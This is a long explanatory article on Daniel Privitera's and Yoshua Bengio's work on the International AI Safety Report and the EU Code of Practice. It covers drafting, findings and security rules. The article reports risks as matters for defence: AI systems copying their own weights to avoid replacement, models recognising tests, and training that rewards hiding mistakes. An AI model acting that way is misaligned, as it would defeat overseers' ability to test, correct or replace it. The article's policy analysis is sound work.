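# Daniel Privitera's work with Yoshua Bengio on the International AI Safety Report and the EU Code of Practice

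## Who Privitera and Bengio are, and what the Report and the Code are for

Daniel Privitera is the founder and executive director of the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin. In 2024 and 2025 he worked under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on two documents about general-purpose AI, which is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, like the large models behind chatbots. The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") reviews scientific evidence. Bengio chaired it, and Privitera was lead writer of its first edition. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Bengio chaired the working group that drafted the Code's rules on technical risk mitigation, and Privitera was one of its two vice-chairs.

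### The two men

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He is known for his work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which is the method behind today's large AI models. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In October 2023, a month before he was appointed chair of the Report, he warned in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) that AI with superhuman abilities could emerge within a few years and that nobody could yet guarantee control over it. TIME has since called him "a sober voice on extreme risks".

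Privitera was much less well known than Bengio. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) introduced him to German readers as a PhD candidate at Oxford and the head of KIRA. The short biography in Founders Pledge's *Daniel Privitera* focuses on his post at KIRA and his work as lead writer of the Report.

KIRA is short for Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen, or Centre for AI Risks and Impacts. It has been on the German parliament's public lobby register since January 2024. In its latest entry, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), KIRA describes itself as a think tank that studies the effects of advanced AI on society and helps politicians and the public to understand the technology. It is a small organisation. In an earlier entry, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), it declared between €140,000 and €150,000 in donations for 2024,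 the year in which work on the two documents overlapped. It reported spending €40,000 to €50,000 on lobbying that year, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. In 2025 donations rose to between €170,000 and €180,000, roughly two thirds of it from the GTR Foundation, and spending on lobbying more than doubled. KIRA named no AI company among its large donors for either year, and it reported no public grants above €10,000.

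According to those entries, KIRA also lobbied for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. The law had originally dealt only with narrow AI, such as driver-assistance systems. KIRA asked for binding duties, such as transparency and evaluation, on the companies that provide the models and not just on the people who use them. In December 2023 the EU's negotiators produced a draft with such duties, and KIRA then urged the German government to approve it in the Council, where the member states vote.

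Privitera had argued his own case a few weeks earlier, when those negotiations were stuck. Germany, France and Italy wanted to exempt foundation models from the Act's strict rules. (A foundation model is a large model that developers adapt for many different products; the term overlaps heavily with general-purpose AI.) In Visser's interview *AI Act* (2023), published on 24 November under the headline "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models", Privitera argued that letting developers in the United States write their own rules would harm Europe. Going by the headline and this argument, he opposed both the exemption and strict rules for every model. The Act as adopted similarly places modest duties on all providers and heavier ones on providers of the most capable models, but this similarity is not evidence that KIRA's lobbying caused it.

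Privitera next wrote about the German state with Anton Leicht, his colleague at KIRA. On 21 October 2024, when the drafting of the Code had just begun, they wrote in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* (Privitera and Leicht, 2024) that AI had grown from a niche topic into a central part of economic and security policy. They wrote that other countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities, recruiting technical talent and convening expert committees, and that Germany showed far too little of this determination. One of their reasons for urgency was that Germany would soon have to implement the AI Act.

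By the following year, the demand for expertise had become a call for a German AI security institute. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, complained that Germany was still outside the international network of AI safety institutes. KIRA sent their article to the Chancellery and three ministries. In its register entry, KIRA proposes a scientific institute with no regulatory powers that would spot AI-related threats to national security early and advise the government on them. It wants the institute to be a state-owned company, free of the usual limits on public pay, and eventually to have access to classified material.

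Privitera took up the same proposal under his own name in *Eine Strategie für das KI-Zeitalter* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Wirtschaftsdienst* written with Monika Schnitzer, the economist who chairs Germany's council of economic experts. They asked for an AI Security Institute with direct links to political decision-makers. Most of the editorial, though, is about strengthening Germany's AI industry. They pointed out that the JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich has about 24,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, while the large American technology companies each have several hundred thousand. They called Germany's planned "gigafactory" of 100,000 GPUs welcome but far from sufficient. They also doubted that any data centre yet had adequate protection against state-funded hackers, and wanted security built into new ones from the start.

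The editorial's author note lists Privitera's post at KIRA, then his role as lead writer of the Report. The editorial makes policy demands, which the Report may not do, but that neutrality rule applies to the Report's text. The Report's published procedures call for transparency about contributors' interests and do not forbid contributors to argue for policies elsewhere.

### The Report's mandate

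The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had proposed that a global panel of experts publish a report on the state of AI science. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that the countries present had agreed to the idea and that Bengio would chair the first edition. Sunak named as his model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body through which scientists assess climate research for governments.

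The UK government published the terms the same day, in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio's team was to summarise the best existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, the most advanced models of the time, and to identify priorities for further research. It was not to produce new material or make policy or regulatory recommendations, although the government hoped the result would inform international and domestic policy. The project changed its name twice, from "State of the Science" to "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI" and then to "International AI Safety Report".

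In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out fuller rules. The writers had to state where experts agree and, where they disagree, explain why. Because the field moves fast, they could cite high-quality sources that had not been peer reviewed. One principle reads: "Reports will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations."

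The same rules gave Bengio, as chair, the final decision on the Report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with members nominated by governments and international organisations, would comment on drafts. If its members could not agree, Bengio would decide, and dissenters could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but no government had a comparable veto over the Report.

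The British state nevertheless stayed close to the work. It provided the secretariat, hosted by the UK AI Safety Institute, which coordinated edits after the panel's feedback and advised Bengio on making the text suitable for a policy audience. The Crown also holds the copyright. The UK government says in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that neither governments nor industry influenced the content. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, repeat for the second edition that the writing team had full discretion. Both statements come from parties to the arrangement, but the written rule that gave the chair the final say supports them. In his foreword to the first Report, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, also wrote that the government's agreement to complete independence had been important to him.

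The Report is neutral on policy but still covers much that matters to policymakers. One of the first edition's three core questions was which techniques exist to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI, so its writers had to judge how well safeguards work, but they did not say who should be required to use them. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues likewise describe an "evidence dilemma" without taking a side. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

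Bengio has been less reserved when writing for himself. In a blog post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) noted that the interim version made no policy recommendations, "as requested". But his own main takeaways included the advice that societies and policymakers should use their power to shape AI "as soon as possible", though he named no law or measure.

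### The law behind the Code

The AI Act places duties on every company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and must give information to the firms that build products on its model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

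Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A supercomputer performing a billion billion of these steps every second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The threshold is a proxy for risk because it measures the computation used in training, while harm depends on what the model can do and who uses it. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class, and lets the Commission add models below it.

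Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against theft and tampering. The Act states these duties in a few lines. It does not specify which tests are adequate, how much risk is acceptable or how soon after an incident a report is due, and the Code is meant to supply such details. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and the one on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs must, for example, answer a downstream firm's request for documentation within 14 days and report a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure within two days.

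Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the legal duties underneath it whether or not they sign. Those duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling a model, took effect on 2 August 2026. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the AI Office that its own methods satisfy the duties. A signatory can point to the Code instead, and the Commission has offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But following the Code does not guarantee compliance on copyright, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, because national courts and the EU's Court of Justice have the final word on the law.

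The Report and the Code treat the testing of models before release differently. Bengio and colleagues report that such tests have become less reliable because more models can now tell a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed. Governments are free to decide how to respond to this finding. Under the Code, a company must still run state-of-the-art tests, allow a safety margin for what they might miss, and go ahead with the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The Code's drafters had to decide what companies must do while the evidence was still incomplete, a decision the Report's writers were instructed to leave to others.

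## Writing the first Report, November 2023 to January 2025

In its rules of February 2024, the UK government provided for a chair, a writing group, senior advisers, an Expert Advisory Panel and a secretariat, but did not mention a lead writer or a scientific lead. Three months later, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the preliminary version known as the Interim Report, used both titles without describing the duties. Any account of what Privitera did therefore has to start from the contributor lists, the rules for the other roles and a few remarks by participants.

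### The offices

Bengio's powers as chair are the best documented. He had the final say on scope and wording, appointed the writers and senior advisers, and chaired the panel's meetings. The rules required at least two meetings for each report. According to its disclaimer, the first Report does not represent the views of Bengio, any other individual contributor or any government. This is consistent with his authority over the text because the Report summarises other people's research, and he was responsible for the quality of the summary without having to agree with every position in it.

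Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead, is a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate from Oxford. According to a conference biography, SCAI's *Sören Mindermann* (2025), he worked at Mila under Bengio's supervision. He and the secretariat were the contacts for questions about the Report's content, which suggests that he was responsible for its scientific accuracy.

The Interim Report listed Privitera first in the writing group, with "lead writer" in brackets after his name. The first Report listed him under his own heading, directly after Mindermann's. The Social Science Research Council's catalogue also lists Bengio, Mindermann and Privitera in that order, followed by the other writers alphabetically. The title "lead writer" suggests that he was in charge of the whole text. But neither he nor Mindermann seems to have published an account of the drafting, so it is unclear how they divided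 the work, how much Privitera wrote himself and whether he settled disputes between writers. At the launch, Mindermann posted only that he was proud to have served as scientific lead, "working under Yoshua Bengio".

Specialists led at least some sections. The MIT Media Lab's page on Bengio's Report credits Tobin South with the two sections on privacy and Shayne Longpre with the one on copyright. According to Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, led the section on open models and based it on a 2023 workshop there. Privitera's KIRA colleague Philip Fox joined the writing group after the Interim Report.

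The senior advisers gave the writers direction and advice. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, who had written a book with Kapoor about AI's risks and hype. The Expert Advisory Panel had one member each for 30 countries, the EU, the UN and, for the first Report, the OECD. Some were academics and others officials, such as Juha Heikkilä of the AI Office, which was by then also organising the Code. According to the government's membership list, the panel members' role was to advise Bengio and promote the findings in their own countries.

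Eight of the ten people in the secretariat came from the UK AI Safety Institute and two from Mila. The secretariat recruited writers and organised the outside review. Bengio had kept companies out of the Interim Report to avoid conflicts of interest, but 14 companies and 19 civil society organisations took part in reviewing the first Report. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI is not listed as a reviewer of the first Report, though it is listed for the 2026 edition. The UK government says that Bengio and the writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed". The acknowledgements list the reviewers but not what they asked for, so an outsider cannot tell which changes companies prompted.

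| Office | Interim Report, May 2024 | First Report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 |
| Scientific lead | 1 | 1 |
| Lead writer | 1 | 1 |
| Other writers | 15 | 28 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 |
| Names listed | 76 | 96 |

The total of 96 matches the figure in Bengio's foreword. The Report's abstract and the government's web page both give 100 experts, without explaining the difference. Counting the secretariat would give 106, so rounding is the most likely reason. The Interim Report gives a total of 75 experts, one fewer than it lists, probably because Bengio did not count himself. A press release, Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), has the right total but describes all 96 as nominees of governments and international organisations, when only the 33 panel members were.

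### From the Interim Report to publication

The government had planned two publications for 2024, one in the second quarter and one in the fourth. Bengio's team finished the Interim Report on time, six months after the Bletchley summit, and presented it at the AI Seoul Summit in May. In a closing note, Bengio wrote that because of the short timetable, the report omitted many important issues or covered them only briefly. He wanted the next version to cover more research and to be more explicit about how convincing a study was, given its methods. He also asked for more on the environment and on the "AI divide" between countries, and invited companies and civil society to submit evidence.

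Panel members had the right to have dissenting views printed in the Interim Report, and one of them, Ireland's representative Ciarán Seoighe, used it. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission and wanted future versions to cover regulatory approaches alongside technical ones.

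The full Report has no separate page of differing views. Its key findings include a warning that uncertainty about AI can lead to fatalism, followed by a reminder that people's choices will determine the outcome. This passage may be an answer to Seoighe, but the Interim Report had already made a similar point about choices, and Bengio does not say where the warning came from. Kapoor told Ali that it was helpful even to lay out where experts with "wildly different opinions" disagree, because those areas often need more work.

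In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, credited the project with achieving a great deal in a short time, but criticised its narrow scope, its limited set of stakeholders and a mandate that was about to run out. The UN was meanwhile moving towards its own report. The Carnegie Endowment soon became one of the project's outside reviewers, and the UK government agreed to keep providing the secretariat, with Bengio as chair for another year. The scope remained limited to general-purpose AI.

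All 15 of Privitera's fellow writers on the Interim Report stayed on, and 13 more joined them. Bengio lists three main changes. The writers tightened the scientific rigour of every section, added topics such as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and restructured the Report for policymakers by pointing out gaps in the evidence and the main challenges they faced. The team stopped writing on 5 December 2024, and the UK government published the Report on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the AI Action Summit in Paris.

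### The Chair's note on o3

Between those two dates, in December 2024, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio left the text as it was and added a two-page first-person note before the key findings. He wrote that, on one test of abstract reasoning, o3 had made a breakthrough that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach.

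He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. They also suggested that developers could overcome earlier limitations through inference scaling, letting a trained model use more computing power on each problem. This makes a model more expensive to use, but he pointed to R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 performed on open-ended, real-world tasks, so he could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team wrote its risk assessments.

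The collective text stayed as the contributors had left it, except for small daggers beside the affected findings to refer readers to the note. As chair, Bengio could have changed the wording himself. By writing separately, he avoided attributing to the other contributors a judgement about results that came out after they had finished. He also kept to the ban on policy recommendations. The only thing he called urgent in the note was more research into what results like o3's mean for safety and security.

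### What the first Report found

The first Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries, and which techniques exist to reduce them. Bengio and the writers found that capabilities had advanced rapidly and that experts disagreed about whether future progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. By "systemic" they meant the effects of widespread use, such as job losses, and not the AI Act's legal category. Harms such as scams and biased outputs were already well established. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks was still emerging, and some experts thought such risks were decades away while others expected society-wide harm within a few years.

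They found that useful techniques for mitigating risks existed, but that the best of them often had serious limitations. Nobody could offer the numerical risk estimates or guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. One cause is that general-purpose AI has too many uses for a developer to test them all. Another is that developers train these models instead of programming them line by line, and understand little about how the finished model works inside. Methods for explaining why a model gave a particular answer were improving but remained severely limited.

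One weakness was testing, for which companies mostly relied on what the Report calls "spot checks", observing a model's behaviour in a set of specific situations. These checks can reveal hazards before release, but they often miss them or overestimate or underestimate their size, because test conditions differ from real use. Outside evaluators could in principle catch more, but they often needed more time, more direct access to models and training data, and more information about the company's methods than companies typically gave them.

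Training a model to behave safely also had limited success. In adversarial training, for instance, developers show a model inputs designed to make it misbehave, so that it learns to resist them. With low to moderate effort, attackers could still find new inputs that worked. Bengio and the writers concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. They also reported evidence that training may reward a model for making its mistakes harder to spot, because developers train models on human ratings and human raters miss errors in difficult answers.

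A developer can add further protection once a model is in use, for example by monitoring its performance and filtering harmful requests and answers. Moderately skilled users could often get around these filters. Combining several layers of defence with human oversight improved safety but added cost and delay. These measures don't help much once a developer has released an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the copies or make sure they all receive a safety update.

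The Report recommends no rule for such models but describes broad agreement on measuring their danger by "marginal" risk, which is how much a release adds to what people can already do with closed models or other technology. Kapoor gave Ali the example of a 2023 class at MIT, which showed that a language model could help malicious actors create a bioweapon, although all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. On that reasoning, releasing the model would have added little to the risk, at least in terms of information.

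The Report's discussion of when to act begins with how quickly risks can appear. For example, cheating with AI at schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year. Such jumps make the evidence dilemma worse, since there may be little time left to act once the proof arrives. The Report describes two kinds of safety framework that might help. In one, evidence of a new danger triggers protective measures agreed in advance. In the other, a developer must produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Given the Report's own findings on testing, both have a weakness. The first works only if tests detect the danger, and the second depends on how good the developer's evidence is.

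### What the 2026 edition changed

The second edition, published in February 2026, is narrower. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leave out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's new scientific panel on AI. They also use forecasting research to give policymakers more specific scenarios. The discussion of open-weight models moves from the chapter on risks to the one on risk management, which also has a new section on how society can become more resilient.

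Their findings on mitigation are mixed. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. Testing had become less reliable, partly because models can now often recognise a test. According to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*, the new edition also describes an "evaluation gap" between test scores and real-world behaviour. It arises when a model has already seen the test material in training, or when a test covers too narrow a set of tasks.

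In an interview at the launch, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that capabilities were still advancing much faster than the means of managing their risks. He gave the example of hacking, where he thought models had become useful to attackers far faster than defenders had learned to detect and block such use.

### The criticism that the Report is too technical

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe's response to the first Report, challenged its approach to mitigation from the standpoint of system safety. This branch of engineering treats safety as a property of technology, people and organisations together. Dobbe called the Report's main conclusions comprehensive and informative, and credited it with discussing competitive pressure and how little companies tell governments. But Dobbe objected that the field still treats safety as mainly a technical matter,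 although reliability and safety are different. For example, a model that nearly always gives accurate medical answers is reliable, but a clinic that stops checking them can still harm its patients.

In his blog post on the Interim Report, Bengio called AI safety a "socio-technical" subject that needs many disciplines. The first Report has a section on the societal obstacles to managing risk, but the chapter that contains it is called "Technical approaches to risk management", and most of the remedies in that chapter are changes to models or software. These changes do little about the competitive pressure that the chapter identifies as a reason companies neglect safety.

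The ban on policy recommendations explains only part of this imbalance. Bengio and the writers could have reviewed the evidence on how well inspections or liability rules work in other industries without recommending either, much as they reviewed adversarial training. Seoighe had asked for something similar in 2024. The 2026 edition partly addresses the criticism, since its chapter is now called simply "Risk management" and covers institutional as well as technical challenges. Bengio and colleagues thank Dobbe in that edition as an informal reviewer.

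## Drafting the Code's rules on risk mitigation, September 2024 to July 2025

On 30 September 2024 the AI Office announced who would draft the Code, including Bengio and Privitera. The two still had about two months of writing left on the first Report.

### The 13 drafters

The AI Office had invited experts to apply and chose 13 of them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Office looked for expertise and independence and tried to balance countries and genders. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, other businesses, civil society and universities attended the opening meeting online. The chairs and vice-chairs had to combine the participants' input into a text, lead their groups' meetings and revise the text after each round of comments. They also held workshops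 with the companies that build the models, and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. The AI Office organised the process and gave legal advice.

Bengio chaired Working Group 3, on technical risk mitigation, with Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. In its biography of Privitera, the AI Office mentions only his post at KIRA and his work as lead writer of the Report, so the Report was probably his main credential for the role.

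Rajkumar, a doctoral student in AI at Cambridge, had more experience inside government. He had advised the British secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, and in that post he co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute, which later hosted the Report's secretariat. Before that he was a researcher at Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Both vice-chairs had earlier links to Bengio, but it is unclear whether Bengio had any say in their selection or how the three men divided the drafting. The drafts name all 13 chairs and vice-chairs without crediting anyone with particular passages.

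At least three other drafters of the Code worked on the first Report. Nuria Oliver, who co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, sat on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the same group, was one of the Report's writers. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired the group on governance, was one of the Report's senior advisers.

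The two projects were busiest at the same time. The European Commission released the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), three weeks before the Report's writers stopped work. Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 responses, and the second draft came out on 19 December. The drafters warned in its opening statement that an unchanged passage was not necessarily settled, because they might not have got to it yet.

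### From the first draft to the final text

The first two drafts have a separate part on technical risk mitigation, which shows what Working Group 3 was responsible for. From March 2025 the drafters merged the three systemic-risk groups' work into one section, so the rules in the last two columns of this table are matched by subject.

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
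|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mitigations | Measure 12 | Commitment 11 | Commitment II.6 | Commitment 5 |
| Security mitigations | Measure 12 | Commitment 12 | Commitment II.7 | Commitment 6 |
| Whether to go ahead with a model | Measure 14 | Commitment 13 | Commitment II.5 | Commitment 4 |
| Report on each model | Measure 13 | Commitment 5, outside the group's part | Commitment II.8 | Commitment 7 |

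Under the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), companies would mostly write their own rules. Each company would list levels of risk and the protections it would apply at each level to keep the risk from becoming "intolerable". It would also describe when it would stop developing or releasing a model, but it could still go ahead after such a stop by presenting a cost-benefit analysis.

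The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) omits that option. A company that had stopped would have to add protections and then show that the risk was acceptable. The first draft had mentioned decisions that might "require authorisation" from outsiders such as the AI Office. After feedback, the drafters clarified that companies did not need anyone's permission and only had to disclose whether outsiders had a say.

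Some respondents had asked which safety measures companies would have to take. The drafters listed six kinds to consider, such as filtering training data and restricting a model to vetted users, but made none of them compulsory. They explained that the field had few solutions known to work, and that a fixed list could become outdated or even "actively counterproductive".

The second draft also contained numerical targets, such as applying the security measures to 100% of the copies of an unreleased model. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such targets and relied on stricter reporting instead. The drafters also cut the number of commitments on systemic risk from 19 to 16, and then to 10 in the final text.

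The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The Commission received the final version on 10 July, less than a month before the legal duties took effect.

### What the final text requires

Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair of the working group on risk assessment, posted the final text on an unofficial website, *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025). The mitigation rules start from a company's own definition of acceptable risk. For each systemic risk, the company must normally define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For example, a tier for cyber-attacks might begin where a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The company must explain in advance why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

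The company then tests the model and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, for later improvements in the model, and for users who get around the safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable, the company may proceed. If not, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risk again.

The company chooses its own safety mitigations, but they must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Such pressure includes jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safety training, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove that training. The company must also test how well its mitigations work and estimate how likely they are to become less effective.

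This standard is demanding, because attackers could still easily defeat safety training when the first Report came out. The Code's examples of protections include filtering requests and answers, opening access gradually, and techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Companies can use these techniques only if researchers develop them for general-purpose AI.

The security rules work differently because the drafters could borrow from established computer security practice. An appendix lists specific measures and the purpose of each, and a company can replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

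### The example of model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model without the developer's filters or retrain it for harmful purposes. The drafters therefore had to decide which kinds of thieves a company should be able to stop.

RAND, an American research institute, had published a scale for this in 2024. It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company can probably stop:

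- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3: cybercrime groups and insiders, such as employees.
- Level 4: routine operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, most of them run by states.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

In November 2024 the drafters had not set a security level and asked participants which standards should apply. In December they chose Level 3, which would require companies to protect unreleased weights against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders. They encouraged companies that expected attacks by states to aim for Level 4 or higher. They said they expected feedback on the level.

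Bengio explained the choice to security specialists on 8 February 2025, two days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. In the talk, *EU CoP's Security Focus* (Bengio, 2025), he called Level 3 "for now, a good compromise". He thought it might be too early to enforce Levels 4 and 5. They would need new research, which he wanted governments to fund on a massive scale. He also mentioned "some pushback" against Level 3, which made the audience laugh, but did not say who was objecting or why.

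Earlier in the talk, Bengio had told the audience to think about protecting the AI of the next one to three years, which would be much more capable than the AI of the day. Such models would be more attractive to states, but Level 3 does not protect against a determined state. Bengio proposed making the higher levels cheaper and easier to implement before requiring them. That is reasonable if the necessary research is done in time, but the Code could not ensure that it would be.

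Bengio also argued that an AI system could itself be an insider threat, for example by copying its own weights to another computer to avoid being replaced. The December draft had not covered this threat. The third draft, published a month later, required protection against insider threats "from humans or AI systems". It kept Level 3, "or equivalent", as the minimum and committed companies to reaching higher levels under conditions set out in its detailed measures.

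The final text doesn't mention RAND. Each company must instead define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to include outside attackers not backed by a state, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. To meet the goal, a company must, among other things:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights;
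- encrypt stored copies, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, in memory that does not keep the data;
- limit who and what can reach the weights, and check those permissions at least every six months;
- restrict how much data can leave through any connection to the weights, so that copying them out becomes harder;
- run background checks on staff who could get access;
- isolate models in closed computing environments so that they cannot copy themselves out.

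Siméon Campos, the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, thought little had changed in substance. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), he said the final wording was "essentially security level three". That is a fair description of the attackers companies must guard against, but the drafters had removed the external standard and the words "well-resourced", so a company has more room to argue about how skilled an attacker it must be able to stop. The list of protections also no longer covers the unpublished research insights that the December draft had treated as worth stealing. It is unclear whether the pushback Bengio mentioned led to any of these changes.

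Campos also gave an example of how hard even this level is to reach. Anthropic had recently removed insider threats from the definition of one of its security standards, ten days before releasing a model the standard applied to. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk. Campos suspected that it had also found protecting against insiders harder than expected. He doubted that all companies would meet the Code's security rules by mid-2026.

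The first Report set no security level, but two parts of the Code's security rules resemble points in it. The duty to protect weights ends when the company publishes them, which fits the Report's point that a developer cannot recall them afterwards. The Code also uses the idea of "marginal" risk, exempting a model from the security rules if it is less capable than one anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open models improve, this exemption will cover more older closed models. Bengio and Privitera worked on both texts, but both ideas were common among researchers, and there is no evidence that the drafters took them from the Report.

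### Objections to the Code

Companies mainly objected to the burden. Shortly before the final text was published, the heads of 46 companies asked the EU to pause the duties on general-purpose AI for two years, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The duties took effect on schedule. The drafters answered concerns about the burden by arguing that the strictest rules should apply to very few companies. In a statement published with the final text, the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Safety and Security chapter, including Bengio, Privitera and Rajkumar, wrote that they had assumed these rules would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. They had also allowed smaller companies to file less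 detailed reports, and reduced the duties for models that are no riskier than one a company has already assessed.

In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission that the third draft made it voluntary for companies to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the Code crucial but wanted it to reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are affected by them.

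This dispute was about which risks the Code should cover, which was outside Working Group 3's part of the Code. But it affected that group's rules, because a company only has to mitigate the risks it has identified. In the final text, every company must look for risks to fundamental rights, and the examples include discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. But only four risks are compulsory for every company: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can leave out discrimination if it concludes that the problem is not specific to the most advanced models, because the AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to those models. The drafters wrote in their statement that they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". Their change partly meets the objection but leaves much of the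 decision to the companies.

Henry Papadatos, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, thought the Code was a large step forward but too lenient in places. Companies choose their own limits for acceptable risk, whereas American aviation rules allow no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The Code also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because the AI Act applies to models on the EU market. Papadatos considered this a serious gap because a company might lose control of a model before selling it.

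### Signatories and enforcement

The first companies signed in the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta refused and that the US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was still not on the list, and neither were major Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

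In the first year, the AI Office could not impose penalties and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Since August 2026 it has been able to inspect models and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million. Papadatos had doubted that a fine of that size would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

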